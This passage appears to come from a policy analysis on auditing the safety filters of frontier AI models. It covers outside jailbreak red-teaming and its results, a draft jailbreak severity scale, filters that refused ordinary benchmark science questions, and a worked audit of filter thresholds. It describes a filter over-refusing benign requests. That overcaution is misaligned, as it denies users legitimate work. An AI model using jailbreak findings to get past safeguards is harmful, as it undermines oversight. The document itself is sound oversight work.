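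The nearest deadlines come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines don't determine whether the auditors will see filter thresholds. The standards would be a good place to require the written record and second approval suggested earlier for changes outside agreed limits.

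### How outsiders test filters now

Most outside testers look for harm that filters miss. Anthropic promised US officials early testing after the June export controls, and is providing technical staff and a "significant compute allocation" for it. The officials judged Fable 5's safeguards favourably but gave no error rate. OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-5.6. It reported the universal jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found, and said the testers had seen the exact wording of the monitor's policy.

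OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. With the filters off, the model completed 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without one, so the jailbreak did not make it noticeably less capable. With the filters on, the jailbreak's success rate was 10.0%, and after OpenAI's fixes it was 0%. The 0% figure applies only to that one attack, which OpenAI had already seen.

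For Astra, OpenAI told four private testing companies which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model able to do the work. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. A report of "no jailbreaks found" therefore depends on what the tester counts as a jailbreak.

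Bug bounties let many more people look for a filter's errors. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. There is no equivalent programme for harmless requests that the filter blocks, although these would be easier to find and safer to publish.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) sets out a more systematic five-step process. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. For a filter, the first step would mean choosing a maximum miss rate before seeing the test results. That would make it harder to loosen the threshold later and call the result adequate. But the process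 concerns misuse, so a developer could complete it without measuring false positives. SecureBio's test is unusual among outside tests in including benign requests.

#### The proposed severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points:

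- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

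A shared scale of jailbreak severity would help people judge a threshold change, because tightening a filter for millions of users makes more sense after a critical jailbreak than after a trivial one. A jailbreak that scores zero for going beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further assessment. The June bypass would have received that rating if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could match it. Anthropic still responded with a classifier that flagged ordinary coding requests more often.

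That first score will therefore be the most disputed. A developer that grades its own jailbreaks has an interest in finding that other models could do the same, because that finding alone can reduce a very broad jailbreak to the lowest level. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which should help, but all four sell AI services. A government or independent assessor should at least repeat the comparison with other models.

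The scale also omits how a fix affects benign users. Two fixes for the same jailbreak would look equally good even if one flagged 1,000 more harmless requests a day and the other flagged 100,000 more. Reporting the extra false positives alongside the severity level would show the difference.

### How filters distort benchmark results

In June 2026, Fable 5's filters refused some of the test questions used by companies that compare AI models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 as a fallback for the questions Fable 5's filters refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

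Both scores are accurate, but neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The first includes many answers by another model, and the second mostly measures how often the filters fired.

The gap between the scores also gives outsiders an estimate of a false-positive rate that Anthropic had not published. If the two scores come from the same answers, then

drop in score = share of questions refused × Opus's accuracy on those questions.

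The filters refused at least 37.6% of the questions, which is the share if Opus answered every refused question correctly. If it answered 90% of them correctly, the filters refused about 42%. These are exam questions with known answers, so nearly all of the refusals were false positives in the ordinary sense.

The problem barely showed up in averages. On the Vals Index, which covers a range of professional tasks, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, even though a chemist would have found the model close to unusable. A published false-positive rate could mislead in the same way unless the provider breaks it down by subject.

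In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 sometimes switched to Opus partway through. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators searched the logs to find the affected tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks Opus took over. The filters may not account for the whole difference, because the tasks that triggered a switch may have been harder anyway. Testing Mythos 5 on the same tasks would have settled this, but Anthropic had not released it to the public.

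An Anthropic rule meant to help detect misuse kept another evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, from running its independent, verified tests on Fable 5. The rule required users to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would not hand over its private questions.

Testing software now deals with some of these problems. *Fallbacks*, UK AISI's guide to its testing program Inspect, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. Testers can make the program report an error instead, or they can switch on fallback, which passes refused tasks to another model, and count how often that model answered. But when another model answers, Anthropic's interface doesn't report which filter caused the refusal. A tester who wants both the practical score and the reasons for refusals has to run the test twice, once with fallback and once without.

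*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes an outside experiment that tested the filter directly by putting harmless academic questions from MMLU to Fable 5 in Claude Code, with Opus 4.8 as a control. A block that occurs on Fable 5 but not on the control probably comes from Fable's stricter filters. According to the report, its rates apply only to the time of the test, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Any benchmark result for a filtered model should therefore include the test date and the number of refusals.

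### An audit in five steps

Outside tests can show how a filter behaves, but not why its provider chose the threshold. An auditor with access to the provider's records could investigate both.

1. *Get the log of threshold changes.* Each entry should give the old and new values, the number of alarms needed to stop a response, the version of the classifier and its rules, the reason, the expected effect on errors and computing, and the name of the person who approved the change. For a two-stage check, the log has to cover both thresholds.
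2. *Measure both errors on fresh, labelled examples.* The benign examples should be a random sample of recent traffic, including requests that the filter passed. Harmful requests are too rare to collect that way, so most of these examples have to come from expert testers and past investigations.
3. *Recompute the best threshold with the computing saving set to zero.* The auditor applies the earlier threshold rule with the losses of everyone affected, not just the provider's share, and also leaves out any profit on an answer. For a two-stage check, the auditor should still count the cost of the second check, since checking every request may be a poor use of money, but should test whether the provider has overstated it.
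4. *Compare this threshold with the one in use.* A stricter threshold in use suggests that saving computing may have mattered. A looser one suggests that the provider wanted to keep sales, avoid the cost of further checks or ignore some of the harm.
5. *Find out who approved the difference.* A gap needs a recorded reason from someone who doesn't answer for the computing budget or for sales.

#### A worked example

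All the figures in this example are invented. A service with flat-fee subscribers handles 10 million requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter sends flagged requests to a cheaper model, which saves 10 cents of computing each time. A weaker answer costs a benign user 20 cents, and a harmful answer costs the public $10,000. The auditor calculates the monthly loss at four thresholds.

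| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests diverted | Loss with the saving set to zero | Loss after the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 20,000 | $504,000 | $502,000 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 100,000 | $220,000 | $210,000 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 400,000 | $240,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 1,000,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 |

The provider uses a threshold of 0.4. Compared with 0.6, this stricter threshold catches four more harmful requests, a benefit worth $40,000, but diverts 300,000 more benign ones, which costs their senders $60,000. It also saves the provider $30,000 in computing. That saving makes 0.4 look best in the last column, and without it 0.6 would be better.

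This isn't yet proof of a financial motive. If the loss from a harmful answer were more than $15,000, a threshold of 0.4 would be better than 0.6 on safety grounds alone. The auditor therefore needs to know which estimate of that loss the provider was using before it changed the threshold. If the log shows that the safety team raised its estimate to $20,000 after testing a new model and then asked for 0.4, the change is justified. If instead the estimate stayed at $10,000, the recorded reason was "extra caution", and the head of computing capacity approved the change during a shortage, the auditor should report that the provider's own estimates don't support the threshold.

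The provider's choice of losses can also hide the opposite problem. If the provider counted only its own loss of $100 per harmful answer, a threshold of 0.8 would seem best, although it misses 30 more harmful requests a month than 0.6. The third step therefore has to include losses to people outside the company.

Measurement error limits how small a gap the auditor can detect. A test set of 5,000 harmful requests would include about 20 that the filter catches at 0.4 but misses at 0.6. Because that number varies by chance, the monthly benefit of the stricter threshold, 0.4, could be anywhere from about $24,000 to $62,000, so the auditor couldn't quite rule out that it is worth the $60,000 it costs users. With 10,000 requests, the range narrows to about $29,000 to $54,000, and 0.6 is clearly better if the requests resemble real attacks. Collecting 10,000 harmful requests from live traffic would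 take ten months even if the provider could recognise them all.

The filter's false positive rate is much easier to measure. In a random sample of 5,000 harmless requests, the filter would flag about 50 at a threshold of 0.6 and about 200 at 0.4.

### Objections to publication and audits

Companies can reasonably object that attackers would read the results. OpenAI withholds its full safeguards report because it contains information that could help attackers. A list of the disguises that a filter misses would show attackers how to get past it, so it belongs in a confidential report to the auditor. Detection rates for whole subjects are much less useful to attackers, and OpenAI has published them for GPT-5.6. The date of a change is more sensitive, since attackers could rush to try a filter that has just been loosened. Publishing the log after a three-month delay would prevent most of that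 and still let outsiders see the pattern of changes.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse an audit. A rival could do little with a threshold of 0.4 without the classifier that produces the scores. Error rates might embarrass a company whose filter is worse than a competitor's, but customers need them to choose between the two. The estimates of losses and computing costs are commercially sensitive, but an auditor can examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

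Privacy is harder to protect, because a person or a model has to read real conversations to label them. Anthropic had a language model grade samples of real traffic to test how Fable 5.1 handles requests to find software flaws, and it combined the results in a way that preserves users' privacy. An auditor could ask for the same method and check the grader on examples from volunteers. However, Anthropic's samples came from traffic that its monitoring probes had selected, so they can't show what the probes missed. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. Business customers who don't share their data may differ from those people, so an audit based on such conversations could miss false positives at a hospital or a security firm. These customers could run the auditor's benign test prompts through their own accounts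 and report only how many the filter flagged.

A provider might also tune its filter for the audit and change it afterwards. The auditor could catch this cheaply by repeating the benign tests unannounced, from accounts the provider can't link to the auditor. The auditor can't do the same with harmful prompts, because an ordinary account that sent thousands of them would soon be suspended. To check how often the filter misses harmful prompts, the auditor has to rely on the provider's cooperation and on records showing that the tested filter is the one customers use.
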